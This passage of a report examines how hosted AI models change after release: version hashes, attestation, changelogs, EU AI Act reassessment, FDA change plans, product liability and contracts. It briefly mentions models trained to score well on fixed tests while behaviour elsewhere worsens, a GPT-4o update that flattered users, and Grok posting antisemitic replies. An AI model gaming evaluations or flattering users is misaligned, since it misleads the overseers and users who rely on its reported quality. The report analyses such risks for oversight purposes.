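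These are good reasons to withhold test questions and details of safeguards, but not the name of the snapshot. A vendor can announce that it replaced version 12 of a classifier with version 13 on Tuesday without explaining what either version blocks. The announcement might prompt attackers to retry their old methods, but persistent attackers would do that anyway. Wan and colleagues make a similar argument about protecting weights from theft. Eight of the 13 companies describe their measures for this, including Anthropic and Google, which cite security as a reason for withholding other information.

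Secrecy also has commercial advantages. Wan and colleagues suggest that a company that reports risks could expose itself to lawsuits, and Abraham and Bucknall expect vendors to resist disclosure rules that add costs and make silent changes harder.

### Hashes, public logs and attestation

Replicate already identifies each deployment by a hash of its files. The hash changes if a single character in the files changes, but nobody can reconstruct the files from it. Abraham and Bucknall regard this as proof that hosts can tie an evaluation to an exact version.

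An AI vendor could adopt the idea without publishing its model. It would calculate separate hashes for the weights, the system prompt and the classifiers, print them in the system card, and return the current ones with every answer. If a classifier's hash in today's answers differed from the one in the card, Tillhelp would know that the vendor had changed that classifier since the evaluation, but not whether the change mattered, because even correcting a comment in the code produces a new hash.

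A customer who receives only text can't calculate the hash of the model that wrote it, so they have to trust the vendor to report the right one. Hashes therefore prevent accidental mix-ups between versions much better than they prevent deception. A false hash would still be clear evidence against the vendor if an inspector later examined its servers.

Apple has gone further with Private Cloud Compute, the servers that handle AI requests its devices can't process themselves. Willison (2024) quotes Apple's promise to publish every version of the server software it puts into service and to record each release in an *append-only log*, a public list that the company can add to but can't secretly edit. Apple's devices send data only to servers that prove they are running software from the list.

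That proof relies on *hardware attestation*, which generally works like this:

1. When a server starts, a protected part of its hardware calculates a hash of the software being loaded.
2. The hardware signs the hash with a secret key that the server's operators can't read.
3. The user's device checks the signature and looks for the hash in the public log.
4. If either check fails, the device doesn't send the request.

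For a hosted model, the process would also have to cover the weights, prompts and classifiers. Few vendors would publish their weights, so the log would contain only hashes, and an independent evaluator with access to the files would have to confirm which hashes belonged to the system it had tested. The retailer could then check the served model without taking the vendor's word, but it would have to trust the evaluator and the hardware maker. A vendor that uses several kinds of chip would need attestation on all of them, and a host such as Azure would need to include its own filters.

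Some of the privacy rules in Apple's system would make AI models harder to repair. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* rules out any special access that would let staff bypass the privacy protections, even during a serious outage, and any way to extend staff access by loading more software onto a running server. An AI vendor under similar rules would have to log a new release before it could correct a faulty system prompt, though it could probably do so within minutes if it had automated the process. Rollback would be easier because the earlier version would already be in the log.

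### Changelogs that software can read

A remedy that takes much less work is a changelog in a standard format that customers' software can check. Only two of the nine vendors provide one, according to Abraham and Bucknall. If each entry listed the component, the affected models, the old and new versions, and the time of the change on each host, Tillhelp's server could check the changelog every hour and run its tests whenever its own model appeared.

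A machine-readable changelog helps only if the vendor records changes that affect the model's behaviour. Anthropic (2026) publishes its developer changelog as structured text that a program can read, but many entries concern the API and its documentation, such as which header to send with a request. These entries are useful to programmers but don't explain why a model has started refusing a task. A changelog also depends on the vendor's honesty, though outside monitoring can provide a partial check. For example, Chauvin and colleagues detected a change at Together AI and then found it in the host's own records.

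### Three triggers for disclosure

Vendors now decide for themselves which changes are important enough to announce. Abraham and Bucknall propose three *triggers*, each with its own duty:

| Trigger | What sets it off | What the vendor must do |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | A large shift in benchmark scores or refusals, or a new dangerous capability | Repeat the full safety evaluation |
| Drift | Answers to a large, fixed set of prompts change by more than a set amount | Update the model's documentation |
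| Component | A change to a system prompt, classifier, retrieval system, router, tool, computing budget or tokenizer | Record the change publicly within a fixed time |

The component trigger would be the easiest to apply, because a vendor knows when it has edited a prompt and doesn't have to measure the effect. It would have required Anthropic to record the instruction to write less that it added to Claude Code in April 2026, which the company left out of its release notes. But the trigger's list of components omits chip settings and sampling code, which caused two of Anthropic's three faults in the summer of 2025. Requiring a record of every change to the serving system would be safer. Most people would never read such a long log themselves, but they could have software read it.

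The other two triggers depend on what the tests measure. OpenAI's flattering GPT-4o update had good capability and safety scores, so a capability trigger would have missed the problem unless the tests covered flattery. A drift trigger might have detected the change in tone, but that trigger would have required only new documentation. Abraham and Bucknall also call their thresholds illustrative and don't say how far a score must move or how many days a vendor has to report a change.

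Vendors could also train their models to do well on a fixed set of tests while behaviour elsewhere got worse. Abraham and Bucknall suggest changing the tests regularly or letting approved outsiders run secret ones. Secret tests are harder to cheat on, but the retailer couldn't repeat them and would have to trust the people who ran them.

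## When does an update need fresh approval?

Vendors mostly decide when to retest a model, but the makers of medical devices, cars and some other products can't. Regulators approve these products based on tests of one version. If a product relies on a hosted model and that model later changes, the approval may apply to a version nobody uses any more. Repeating the approval after every change would keep it up to date but delay fixes.

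Lawmakers have two main options. They can require a new assessment when a change is large enough, or they can approve a described range of changes in advance and let the maker carry them out without further approval.

### Substantial modification in the EU

The EU's AI Act applies its strictest rules to *high-risk* systems, which include hiring software and many medical devices. Before selling one, its *provider* (the company that markets it under its own name) must complete a *conformity assessment* showing that it meets requirements in areas such as accuracy, data and human oversight. Providers of hiring software do the assessment themselves, while makers of high-risk medical devices need an outside body to do it.

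After a *substantial modification*, the law treats the system as new and the provider must assess it again. Under Article 3(23), a change after release is substantial if it meets both of these conditions:

- The initial assessment did not foresee or plan the change.
- The change affects the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements, or alters the purpose for which the provider assessed it.

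CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper from a Brussels think tank, applies the definition to software that a retailer uses to rank applicants for entry-level jobs:

| Change | Is it a substantial modification? |
|---|---|
| The retailer also uses the software to choose staff for promotion, feeds it attendance records and adds video analysis | Probably |
| The retailer uses it for all vacancies | Unclear |
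| The retailer retrains it on the last 12 months of applications | Unclear |
| The retailer changes the scoring weights and lowers the cut-off for the shortlist | Unclear |
| The software's maker replaces the general model inside it | Depends on what the initial assessment foresaw |

The definition sets no minimum size for the effect on compliance and doesn't require it to be harmful. *Recital 128*, an explanatory note in the Act, is even broader and covers any change that "may affect" compliance, such as a new operating system. Read literally, that could include almost any update to a hosted model, because the model's maker can rarely rule out an effect before testing. In June 2026 the European Commission was still preparing guidelines on which changes count.

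When a modified product needs a new assessment, the EU's general guide to product rules lets the maker reuse tests and documents for anything the modification did not affect. CERRE expects this guide to influence the AI Act. Reuse helps a company that has added a video feature much more than one that has changed its model, because a new model can affect every answer.

Article 43(4) exempts changes that the provider planned and assessed in advance, but only in systems that keep learning after release. A hosted model's weights normally stay fixed between versions, so replacing one version with another doesn't easily fit this exemption. The product maker would probably have to argue that it had planned for the replacement in its initial assessment. Although the maker couldn't have tested a model that didn't exist yet, it could have described which replacements it would consider and what tests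 they would have to pass.

Even a staged rollout may need fresh approval. The Act exempts research and testing before release, but not testing in real-world conditions. If a company sends 1% of live traffic to a new version of a high-risk system, a regulator could treat that as research or as the release of a modified system. If the regulator treats it as a release, the company might have to finish a new assessment before starting the test that would show whether the change was safe.

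### When responsibility moves to the product maker

Article 25 sets out who must do this work. Anyone who substantially modifies a high-risk system becomes its provider, as does anyone who gives an ordinary system a high-risk purpose. A company that builds a CV-filtering tool on a general chatbot's API therefore takes on a provider's duties for a high-risk system, even though it has not changed the model.

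The original provider must then give the new provider the information and technical access it needs, unless the original provider has clearly ruled out high-risk uses. Suppliers of components for high-risk systems have a separate duty to agree in writing what help they will give, and CERRE points out that this duty has no such exception. It is unclear whether a vendor that bans high-risk uses in its terms would still have to help under the second duty.

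Neither duty clearly entitles a product maker to advance notice of an update. Article 53 requires vendors of general-purpose models to give product makers documentation and keep it up to date. The European Commission's *General FAQ* lists the contents, including the model's intended tasks, technical specifications, integration instructions and information about its training data. This information would help a product maker choose a model, but the list doesn't include a record of changes to safety classifiers or a warning before each change.

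### Rules for the general model

The AI Act doesn't require vendors to get approval before releasing a general-purpose model. They must document the model and, if it is among the most capable, assess and reduce its *systemic risks*, meaning large-scale risks to areas such as public health and security.

Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a vendor's changes to its own model never create a new one, however large. A model's life begins with its main training run and includes everything the vendor does to it afterwards. An update therefore can't restart the process, but the vendor must keep documents current and assess systemic risks throughout the model's life.

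Further training can still trigger a new duty. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ calculations in total. Suppose a vendor releases a model trained with 9.0 × 10²⁴ calculations and later uses another 1.5 × 10²⁴ to improve it. This brings the total to 1.05 × 10²⁵, so the vendor must notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that the model will exceed the threshold.

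Another company that modifies the model becomes a provider of a general-purpose model only if its modification uses more than a third of the computing that went into training the original. Its duties then cover only the modification. The law firm Freshfields explains that if the company can't find or estimate the original figure, it can use a third of 10²⁵ floating-point operations as the threshold for a model with systemic risk.

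Few companies will reach that threshold. A common estimate of training compute is 6 × the number of weights × the number of tokens. Fine-tuning a model with 100 billion weights on 100 million tokens takes about 6 × 10¹⁹ calculations. A third of 10²⁵ is about 55,000 times as much. Rewriting a system prompt takes no training.

The EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025, comes closer to a test for updates. Vendors that sign its safety chapter, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, give the EU's AI Office a report on each model with systemic risk. They must update the report if they have reason to believe that something has materially undermined their case that the risks are acceptable. The code's examples include further training, new tools and more computing for each answer. If vendors make such a change deliberately, they must finish the new risk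 assessment and report before releasing the change. They must also update reports on their most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions.

The code therefore covers more than weights, but it sets no numerical threshold for "materially", and the vendor decides whether its own update qualifies. OpenAI had no release test for flattery in April 2025, so it might have seen no reason to update such a report before launching the GPT-4o version it later withdrew.

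### What applies in December 2026

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the high-risk rules, mainly because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. The duties most relevant to updates now have these dates:

| Duty under the AI Act | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Keep documents on general-purpose models up to date, and assess systemic risks continuously | In force since August 2025, with fines possible since August 2026; models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 |
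| Reassess substantially modified systems for listed uses such as hiring | Starts on 2 December 2027 |
| Reassess substantially modified systems in regulated products such as medical devices | Starts on 2 August 2028 |
| Have safeguards against generating non-consensual sexual images of real people and child sexual abuse material | In force since 2 December 2026 |

The last duty can require an update. A provider whose system could foreseeably produce such material must have reasonable safeguards and correct misuse that it observes or learns about. If people find a way round a filter, leaving the system unchanged could be illegal.

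High-risk systems already on the market when the postponed rules start are exempt until their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. This gives makers a reason to release early and then change as little as possible. A company that runs its own copy of a model could do that for years. A product built on a hosted model will have to switch to another version when the vendor retires the original. The regulation doesn't settle whether such a forced replacement counts as a significant change in design.

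### Approving changes in advance

In the United States, a medical device maker generally needs a new review from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before making a change that could significantly affect the device's safety or effectiveness. Since December 2022, the law has let the FDA approve some changes in advance through a *predetermined change control plan*. The maker submits the plan with the device and can later make the changes it describes without another review.

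The FDA's guidance for AI devices, finalised in December 2024, divides the plan into three parts:

- A *description of modifications* lists the specific changes the maker intends to make.
- A *modification protocol* explains how it will manage data, retrain the model, test the result and release the update. It includes the pass marks.
- An *impact assessment* sets out the benefits and risks of the changes, separately and together, and how the protocol controls the risks.

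A plan can cover retraining to improve accuracy or making the software work with another brand of scanner, but not a change to the device's intended use. If a new version fails the agreed tests, the maker can't release it under the plan. Changing the plan usually requires another review.

Only a small minority of authorised AI devices have such a plan. The FDA had authorised about a thousand AI devices by the time it finished the guidance, many of them before the law provided for such plans.

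### A diagnostic product on somebody else's model

Suppose a company called Spotwise sells hospitals software that examines a photo of a mole and advises whether a dermatologist should see the patient urgently. The software sends the photo to a fixed version of a general-purpose AI model. In the tests behind its FDA clearance, the product flagged 950 of 1,000 confirmed melanomas.

The vendor now announces that it will retire the snapshot in 60 days, the minimum notice on Anthropic's API. The FDA aims to decide on ordinary device submissions within 90 days, not counting time spent waiting for the maker's answers. Even if Spotwise applied on the day of the announcement, it could expect to go about a month without an approved product. With six months' notice, it would have about three months to test a replacement and prepare the application.

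A plan could avoid that gap. Spotwise might describe one modification, replacing the snapshot with a later one from the same vendor without changing the product's purpose, inputs or output format. The protocol could require a test on 1,000 confirmed melanomas that nobody had used to adjust the product. The new snapshot would pass only if the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for the share of melanomas it flagged was at least 92%.

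If the new snapshot flags 940, the lower end is:

0.94 − 1.96 × √(0.94 × 0.06 / 1,000) = 0.925

At 92.5%, the snapshot passes. If it flags only 930, the lower end is 91.4%, and Spotwise can't use it under the plan.

The overall score is not enough, because the ten additional misses could all be in one group. Suppose 50 of the melanomas are from patients with dark skin, and the old version flagged 47 of them. If the new version flags 37, the detection rate for these patients falls from 94% to 74%, but the product still passes overall. The protocol needs separate pass marks for such groups, and enough cases in each to make the results meaningful. A real protocol would also limit false alarms, because otherwise a product could pass by flagging every mole.

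The FDA might not accept this plan. The agency wants specific changes that the maker can test, but Spotwise knows little about the design and training of "a later snapshot". The plan also can't rely on rollback for long, because the vendor will soon stop serving the old snapshot.

Changes to the software around the model snapshot are harder to plan for. Suppose the vendor tightens a safety classifier for nude images, and it starts blocking photos of moles on some parts of the body. Spotwise has modified nothing and may have received no notice, but its device no longer does what the FDA cleared. ISO 13485, a quality standard that the FDA built into its rules in February 2026, calls for written agreements, where applicable, that suppliers will give notice before changing what they supply. Vendors' ordinary API terms don't usually promise notice of changes to every classifier. Spotwise would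 need a special contract, or could run an open-weight model itself and control both the model and the filters.

Even a change made under an approved plan can cause trouble in other products, which assessing each product alone would not reveal. CERRE describes a hospital in which one AI system rates patients' risk before surgery, and a second uses that rating to set the alarms that warn staff when a patient gets worse. Suppose a planned update makes the first system more accurate overall, and it now rates 12 patients in 100 as high-risk instead of 20. Eight patients then get looser alarm settings, although nobody has changed the alarm system or tested it with the new ratings.

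### Cars and frontier models

UN Regulation 156, which has applied to all new cars in the EU since July 2024, regulates the process of updating as well as the result. A car maker must have a certificate for its software update system and renew it at least every three years. Before each update, the maker must check whether the change affects anything covered by the car's *type approval*, the official permission to sell that model. If the approval needs extending, the maker must get the extension before releasing the update.

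The maker also keeps a register of approved software versions, with data for checking that nobody has altered the files. An inspector can read an identifier from the car and compare it with the register. This is close to the chain of custody that hosted models lack, and it is easier to achieve with cars because the software is in the vehicle. Drivers must also be told about over-the-air updates, and the car must be able to restore a previous version or enter a safe state if an update fails.

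California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers to publish a report instead of seeking approval. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. They must report on matters such as a model's intended uses before or when they release a new model or a "substantially modified" version of an old one. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk.

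SB 53 leaves it to these large developers to explain how they decide whether a modification is substantial. A developer could include system prompts and classifiers in its criteria, or count only further training. Publishing the criteria lets outsiders criticise a narrow definition, but the law doesn't set a minimum.

### Prompts, classifiers and the cost of asking first

Abraham and Bucknall object that current rules apply mainly to a model's weights, while many changes are made to prompts, classifiers and routing. They are right about rules based on training compute, which miss prompt edits because those involve no training. But the one-third rule was meant to decide which companies take on a model provider's duties, and it would be a poor test of safety even for changes to weights.

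The objection is weaker for high-risk systems, because the AI Act's definition of a substantial modification covers the whole system. CERRE suggests that the Commission's guidelines should list revised prompts, replaced filters and altered safety thresholds among the changes that can matter. The gap is larger for general chatbots, which have no initial conformity assessment to compare a change with. The instructions that made Grok post antisemitic replies in July 2025 could not have been a substantial modification of a high-risk system, because Grok was not sold as one.

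Requiring approval for every prompt and classifier change would do considerable harm. In the earlier example, the vendor repaired a fault a day after its discovery, and in that day it spoiled another 10,000 answers. If the vendor had to wait 90 days for permission, the total would be 900,000. Retesting would also take a lot of work. If a thousand makers of high-risk products each spent 100 hours reassessing after one change to a shared model, they would spend 100,000 hours in total.

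The Future Society's *Proportional oversight for AI model updates can boost AI adoption* proposes full risk assessments for updates that add capabilities or features, lighter checks or none for minor improvements, and encouragement for safety updates. This directs effort sensibly, but a vendor can't always tell in advance which group an update belongs to. For example, Anthropic's instruction to write less looked minor but made Claude Code worse at programming, and Cloudflare's December 2025 outage began with a security fix.

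The FDA has a narrower exception that is easier to apply. A maker generally doesn't need a new review for a software change that only restores the device to its most recently cleared specification, or that strengthens its cybersecurity without affecting anything else. A similar rule for hosted models could let vendors return to an approved version immediately, and make urgent safety repairs provided they test and report them within days. Vendors would need prior approval only for changes outside an agreed range.

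Small changes can still add up. Suppose each update to Spotwise's product lowers the share of melanomas it flags by half a percentage point. A test with 1,000 melanomas can't reliably detect such a small drop, so every version could pass a comparison with the one before it, yet after ten updates the share would have fallen from 95% to 90%. CERRE suggests periodic checks on whether a series of small updates has become a substantial modification, though it warns that these would add work. It also wants routine updates to stay outside the rules. Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, which would benefit from that, supported or gave input to the series in which the paper appeared.

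A fixed pass mark is a protection that takes less work. If the test results matched the true rates, Spotwise's 92% requirement would stop the third update, because the share flagged would be 93.5% and the lower end of the interval would be just below 92%.

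## Who is liable when a remote update causes harm?

Suppose a German company called Homewise launches a subscription app in January 2027 that answers questions about cleaning and repairs. The app runs on a pinned snapshot of an American vendor's model. In March, the vendor replaces its safety classifier with a less strict one because the old one was blocking too many harmless questions about household chemicals.

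The next morning a user called Anna asks how to get rid of a limescale stain that bleach hasn't removed. The model tells her to pour descaler on top. The old classifier would have blocked that answer, but the new one lets it through. Bleach and acidic descaler react to produce chlorine gas, and Anna spends two nights in hospital. Her medical costs, lost wages and compensation for pain come to €15,000.

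No regulator had to approve the new classifier, so the law deals with it only after the injury.

### What each party knew, controlled and promised

| | Knew | Controlled | Promised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor | That the classifier had changed, and how it did in tests | The model and the classifier | Not to change the snapshot's weights |
| Homewise | What its users ask about, but not that anything had changed | The system prompt, the choice of model and any filter of its own | Useful advice about the home |
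| Anna | Her own question | Whether to follow the advice | Nothing |

The vendor kept its promise, because the weights are the same. Homewise did nothing that night.

Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023), in *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains*, argue that responsibility is hard to assign when several companies jointly produce a result. Each company can see only a short way along the chain, a limit they call the *accountability horizon*. Homewise can't see the vendor's classifier tests, and the vendor has thousands of customers and may never have looked at what Homewise sells. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) adds that researchers have documented few of the relationships between such companies.

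*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) gives three reasons why a warning may never reach the company at the end of the supply chain. Suppliers may keep what they know confidential, they may not realise they have created a risk, or the risk may arise only when their products work together. The last reason fits Anna's case well. The model had always been willing to give this advice, and Homewise had no filter of its own because the vendor's had worked.

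The paper suggests dividing responsibility according to what each company contributed, knew, controlled and could have prevented. By that standard the vendor should probably bear most of the cost, although Homewise could have tested for such a well-known hazard. This would be a fair way for the two companies to settle between themselves, but a poor rule for Anna, who would have to work out each company's share before anyone paid her.

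### Liability without fault

The EU's Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), will soon make it easier for people like Anna to claim compensation. Under the directive, someone injured by a defective product doesn't have to show that anybody was careless. It covers products that companies put on the market from 9 December 2026, including free ones supplied as part of a business.

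Software counts as a product under the European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), and the directive's explanatory recitals confirm that this includes software that customers use through the cloud. Homewise is the app's manufacturer because it sells the app under its own name. The vendor made a *component*, a term that covers digital services a product needs to work. Anna can claim the full €15,000 from either company.

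Homewise can't avoid liability by pointing out that the vendor made the change. A manufacturer is liable for a faulty component or update that it integrated or allowed someone else to supply. Homewise chose the vendor's model and presents it as part of the app.

The vendor also can't rely on the model having been safe in January. A manufacturer can normally avoid liability by proving that the defect probably arose after the product went on sale. The directive removes that defence for software still within the manufacturer's control, which includes any software the manufacturer can still update. A vendor can update a hosted model for as long as it serves the model.

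Another defence protects a manufacturer if nobody could have discovered the defect with the knowledge then available. The standard is the most advanced knowledge accessible to anyone, not what the company knew. If an update made a model flatter users in ways that harmed them, the vendor could not excuse itself by saying it had no test for flattery when another company had already published one.

Vendors can also be liable for failing to make an update that safety requires. Makers of installed software have some protection if a customer ignored the patch, but vendors of hosted models don't, because their customers have nothing to install. The recitals state that supplying an update does not in itself show that the earlier version was defective, so a vendor need not delay a repair for fear of admitting fault.

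The directive covers a narrow range of damage. It compensates people, not companies, for:

- death and injury, including medically recognised psychological harm
- damage to property, unless they use it only for work
- loss of data that they don't use for work

If an update makes an AI agent delete someone's family photos, the directive lets the owner claim the cost of recovering them, but it doesn't cover the loss of a freelancer's accounts. It also excludes purely financial loss, discrimination and breaches of privacy. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) likewise says that companies selling AI agents under their own brand are liable without fault for injuries, but not for lost money.

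Most of the damage from bad updates so far falls outside these limits. A shop that pays the wrong refunds because of Tillhelp's assistant and a developer who loses a day's work to a worse version of Claude Code have lost only money. Both would have to rely on their contracts or on ordinary national law.

### Getting the evidence

Anna still has to prove that the app was defective and that the defect injured her. If she presents enough evidence to make her claim plausible, the court can order the companies to disclose the relevant evidence they have. They may have to compile new documents from their records and present them in a form she can understand. If a company doesn't comply, the court presumes that its product was defective.

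A second presumption helps if the technical questions are still too hard after disclosure. Anna then needs to show only that a defect, or its link to her injury, is likely. She doesn't have to explain how the model works. The companies can present evidence against the presumption.

These powers could matter more for hosted models than for most products. Abraham and Bucknall found that no vendor publishes enough for an outsider to match an answer to the exact system that produced it. A court could order the vendor to say which classifier it was running on the morning Anna asked her question. But a company only has to disclose evidence it has, and the directive leaves disclosure by third parties to national law. Anna would therefore do better to sue both Homewise and the vendor, because if she sues only Homewise, she may get its logs and nothing about the classifier.

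She doesn't have to prove that the *update* caused her injury. An app that tells people to mix bleach and descaler may be defective whether it started doing so in March or January. The update matters more when Homewise and the vendor dispute who should ultimately pay.

Suppose an expert puts Anna's question 1,000 times to each configuration. If the old one gives the dangerous answer once and the new one gives it 20 times, the update accounts for 19 of the new one's 20 dangerous answers, or 95%. If the old one gives it 12 times, the update accounts for only 8 of the 20, or 40%, and probably didn't cause this injury. Nobody can run this test unless the vendor has kept the old classifier. Homewise should therefore ask for a contract that requires the vendor to keep old versions and records of when it used them.

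### What is unclear for a general model

The companies' best argument may be that Anna's injury came from information. The directive doesn't treat information as a product, so it doesn't apply to the contents of an e-book. In 2021, under the old rules, the EU's Court of Justice held that harmful advice in a newspaper column did not make the newspaper a defective product. The column had told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for hours instead of minutes, and this injured a reader.

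Anna could reply that a newspaper only carries advice that somebody wrote, while the app's software produces the advice. The recitals list AI systems as software, and they make a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour responsible for any harm that behaviour causes. Her argument seems stronger, but no court has yet had the chance to apply the new directive.

It is also unclear how safe a general model has to be. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect, given how the maker presents it and how people will foreseeably use it. People can reasonably expect a household-advice app to cover the danger of chlorine gas, but they may expect less of a model sold to programmers for thousands of purposes. Warnings alone can't make a dangerous product safe, so a line such as "AI can make mistakes" would not by itself rule out a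 defect.

The vendor has a further defence if the fault lies in the design of Homewise's app or in Homewise's instructions. If Homewise's system prompt told the model to leave out safety warnings, the vendor could blame the prompt for the answer. Homewise would reply that the prompt was harmless with the old classifier. The directive doesn't specify how to decide whether the prompt or the classifier made the product defective when the fault depends on both.

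The app's launch date also matters. If Homewise had launched it in 2025, the 1985 directive would normally apply, and it was never clear whether that directive covered software. However, a *substantial modification* turns an existing product into a new one, and the recitals apply this to software updates. Unless product safety rules set another test, a modification is substantial if it changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the maker's first risk assessment did not foresee, and also changes or increases the danger. Anna's lawyers would argue that the March update was substantial, to bring the app under the new rules.

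The size of an update also affects how long people can claim. The right to compensation normally ends ten years after the product went on the market, or 25 years for some injuries that are slow to appear. Only a substantial modification restarts the period. If Homewise launched in January 2027 and a small update injured somebody in December 2036, the victim would have about a month to start proceedings. The limit suits a product that only ages, such as a kettle, better than a service that its vendor changes every week.

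Homewise could avoid unexpected updates by running its own copy of an open-weight model. It might then be the only company Anna could sue, because the directive excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a business. Lawyers could argue about whether a commercial developer's free release of model weights qualifies for this exclusion.

### National laws and the deadline

The directive takes effect through national laws, which all 27 member states must have in force by 9 December 2026. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a law firm's summary from August, lists their progress:

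| Progress in August 2026 | Member states |
|---|---|
| Law passed | 3 (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania) |
| Draft law prepared | 12 |
| First steps taken | 7 |
| No known public progress | 5 (Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain) |

Germany has since passed its product liability law. The Bundestag voted for it in the second week of October, according to the press release *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026). *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (Nicolas, 2026) reports that the new rules will cover apps and AI systems from 9 December. Austria will probably be late, because its government had still not put a bill before parliament five days before the deadline (Januschewsky, 2026, *Neue Produkthaftung*).

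A delay can leave an injured person without a claim. People generally can't use a directive against a private company until their country has put it into national law, although courts must interpret existing law to fit the directive where they can. If Anna lived in Austria and parliament had still not acted by March, she might have to argue that the old law already covered software.

The national laws will also differ somewhat. Finland won't let manufacturers argue that nobody could have discovered the defect, but Germany will, except for genetically engineered products. Finland and Sweden have proposed wording that may make it easier for claimants to use the presumption for technically difficult cases. Reed Smith expects courts may have to decide whether the directive allows this.

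In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate directive on AI liability that would have made it easier to prove fault in other kinds of claim, but it withdrew the proposal in 2025. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new liability rules in October 2026. Centre-right members replied that the AI Act was enough, but the Act sets duties for companies and doesn't itself give someone like Anna a right to compensation.

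### Changes to a consumer's service

Anna's contract with Homewise gives her other rights, whether or not anyone is hurt. Article 19 of the EU's Digital Content Directive (2019/770) limits how a business can change a digital service that it supplies to a consumer over time. If a change goes beyond what is needed to keep the service in line with the contract, the business must meet these conditions:

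- The contract allows the change and gives a valid reason for it.
- The consumer pays nothing extra.
- The business tells the consumer about the change clearly.

If the change makes the service worse for the consumer in more than a minor way, the business must also give reasonable advance notice. The consumer can then cancel free of charge within 30 days of the notice or the change, whichever comes later. If Homewise gives notice on 1 March of a change on 10 March, Anna has until 9 April. She loses this right if Homewise lets her keep the unchanged service at no extra cost and that service still meets the contract.

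Homewise can't give notice of a change it doesn't know about, and it can't offer the old version once the vendor has withdrawn it. It is unclear whether a vendor's unannounced change counts as a modification by Homewise. Even if it doesn't, Homewise must still supply a service that matches the contract, and Anna can ask for a repair, a lower price or, if the fault is serious enough, her money back. Homewise may then be able to recover its costs from the vendor.

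The rule works better for a subscription that loses a feature than for an app that gives one dangerous answer. It doesn't provide compensation for Anna's injury. It also protects only consumers, so Tillhelp and the shops it serves have few rights beyond those in their contracts.

### Contracts between companies

Software contracts between businesses often exclude most warranties and limit each side's liability to the fees paid in the previous year. Suppose the vendor's contract with Homewise has such a limit, Homewise pays €60,000 a year, and the March update injures 40 users, who lose €15,000 each, or €600,000 in total.

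The limit does not bind the injured users, because the Product Liability Directive forbids any contract term that would reduce their claims. But it may bind Homewise when it tries to recover the money from the vendor, a question the directive leaves to national law. If it does, and all 40 users sue Homewise, Homewise pays €600,000, gets back at most €60,000 and loses at least €540,000. If they all sue the vendor, the vendor has to pay first. The users' choice of whom to sue could therefore decide whether Homewise survives.

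A court might not enforce the limit. The directive expressly lets small software companies agree with their customers that the customers won't pass claims back to them, which the recitals justify as support for innovation. Homewise could argue that a large vendor should not get the same protection through a liability cap, although the directive doesn't clearly forbid such a cap.

*AI Model Updates* (2026), by the consultancy Gartner, advises sellers to go further. It recommends contracts that describe drift as a natural characteristic of AI systems and not a breach of warranty, set separate liability caps for decisions that AI makes on its own, and make customers responsible for checking high-risk results. This advice doesn't show what contracts contain or what courts will accept. Gartner also warns that drift can change a company's prices without anyone noticing, so its advice would leave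 customers to bear losses that Gartner considers serious.

Such a clause would make it much harder for Tillhelp to claim that a worse model breaks its contract. It would not change Anna's rights, because the law measures a product's safety by what the public can expect. Tillhelp would do better to negotiate for specific promises, such as 30 days' notice of classifier changes, records of each version, and a higher liability cap for harm caused by changes it had no chance to test.

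### Delta's case against CrowdStrike

The best-known lawsuit over a remote update concerns CrowdStrike's faulty detection rules, which crashed Windows computers in July 2024. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights and sued CrowdStrike in Georgia for about $500 million. According to CRN's *5 Things To Watch In Delta's Lawsuit Against CrowdStrike*, Delta alleges that CrowdStrike installed the update without Delta's knowledge or consent, without even minimal testing and without releasing it in stages.

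In May 2025, Judge Ellerbe allowed Delta to pursue claims of gross negligence (extreme carelessness) and computer trespass. The Star's *Delta can sue CrowdStrike over computer outage that caused 7,000 canceled flights* (2025) reports that she also allowed part of a fraud claim, about an alleged false promise not to put an "unauthorized back door" into Delta's computers. Transportation Today's *Georgia judge dismantles most of Delta's $500M lawsuit against CrowdStrike* lists fraud, product liability and deceptive business practices among the claims she rejected. Both reports can be correct if she rejected most of the fraud claim and kept a narrow part.

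The ruling is weak evidence that Delta will win. Georgia judges can dismiss a claim at this stage only if they are certain that it can't succeed, and Delta did not yet have to prove anything. Since then, no court appears to have decided whether CrowdStrike was grossly negligent.

The amount at stake depends heavily on the contract. CrowdStrike's lawyer expects the judge to reject the case or limit damages to "single-digit millions of dollars", less than 2% of what Delta is seeking. Gross negligence matters because courts in many places won't enforce a contract's limit on liability for it.

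A customer of a hosted model would have trouble bringing the claims Delta brought against CrowdStrike. CrowdStrike changed software on Delta's own computers, whereas a vendor that updates a hosted model changes its own servers, so a trespass claim would make little sense. Gross negligence would also be harder to show. Delta argues that CrowdStrike would have found the error by testing the update on a single computer. A vendor might need thousands of test conversations to notice that a model gives worse advice, and a court may hesitate to find extreme carelessness if the vendor ran too few.

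Insurance may not cover the loss either. Law360's *United's CrowdStrike Losses Not Covered, Cyber Insurer Says* reports that United Airlines' cyber insurer refused to pay for the airline's losses from the same outage and told a federal court in Illinois that other parties had already compensated United in full.

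## Who decides whether a model is changed or withdrawn?

A customer that depends on a model may worry that the vendor could change it or switch it off at a critical moment. The US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, gave this as a reason for banning Anthropic's Claude in 2026. Two courts have since ruled on the ban, with opposite results.

### How the Pentagon came to ban Claude

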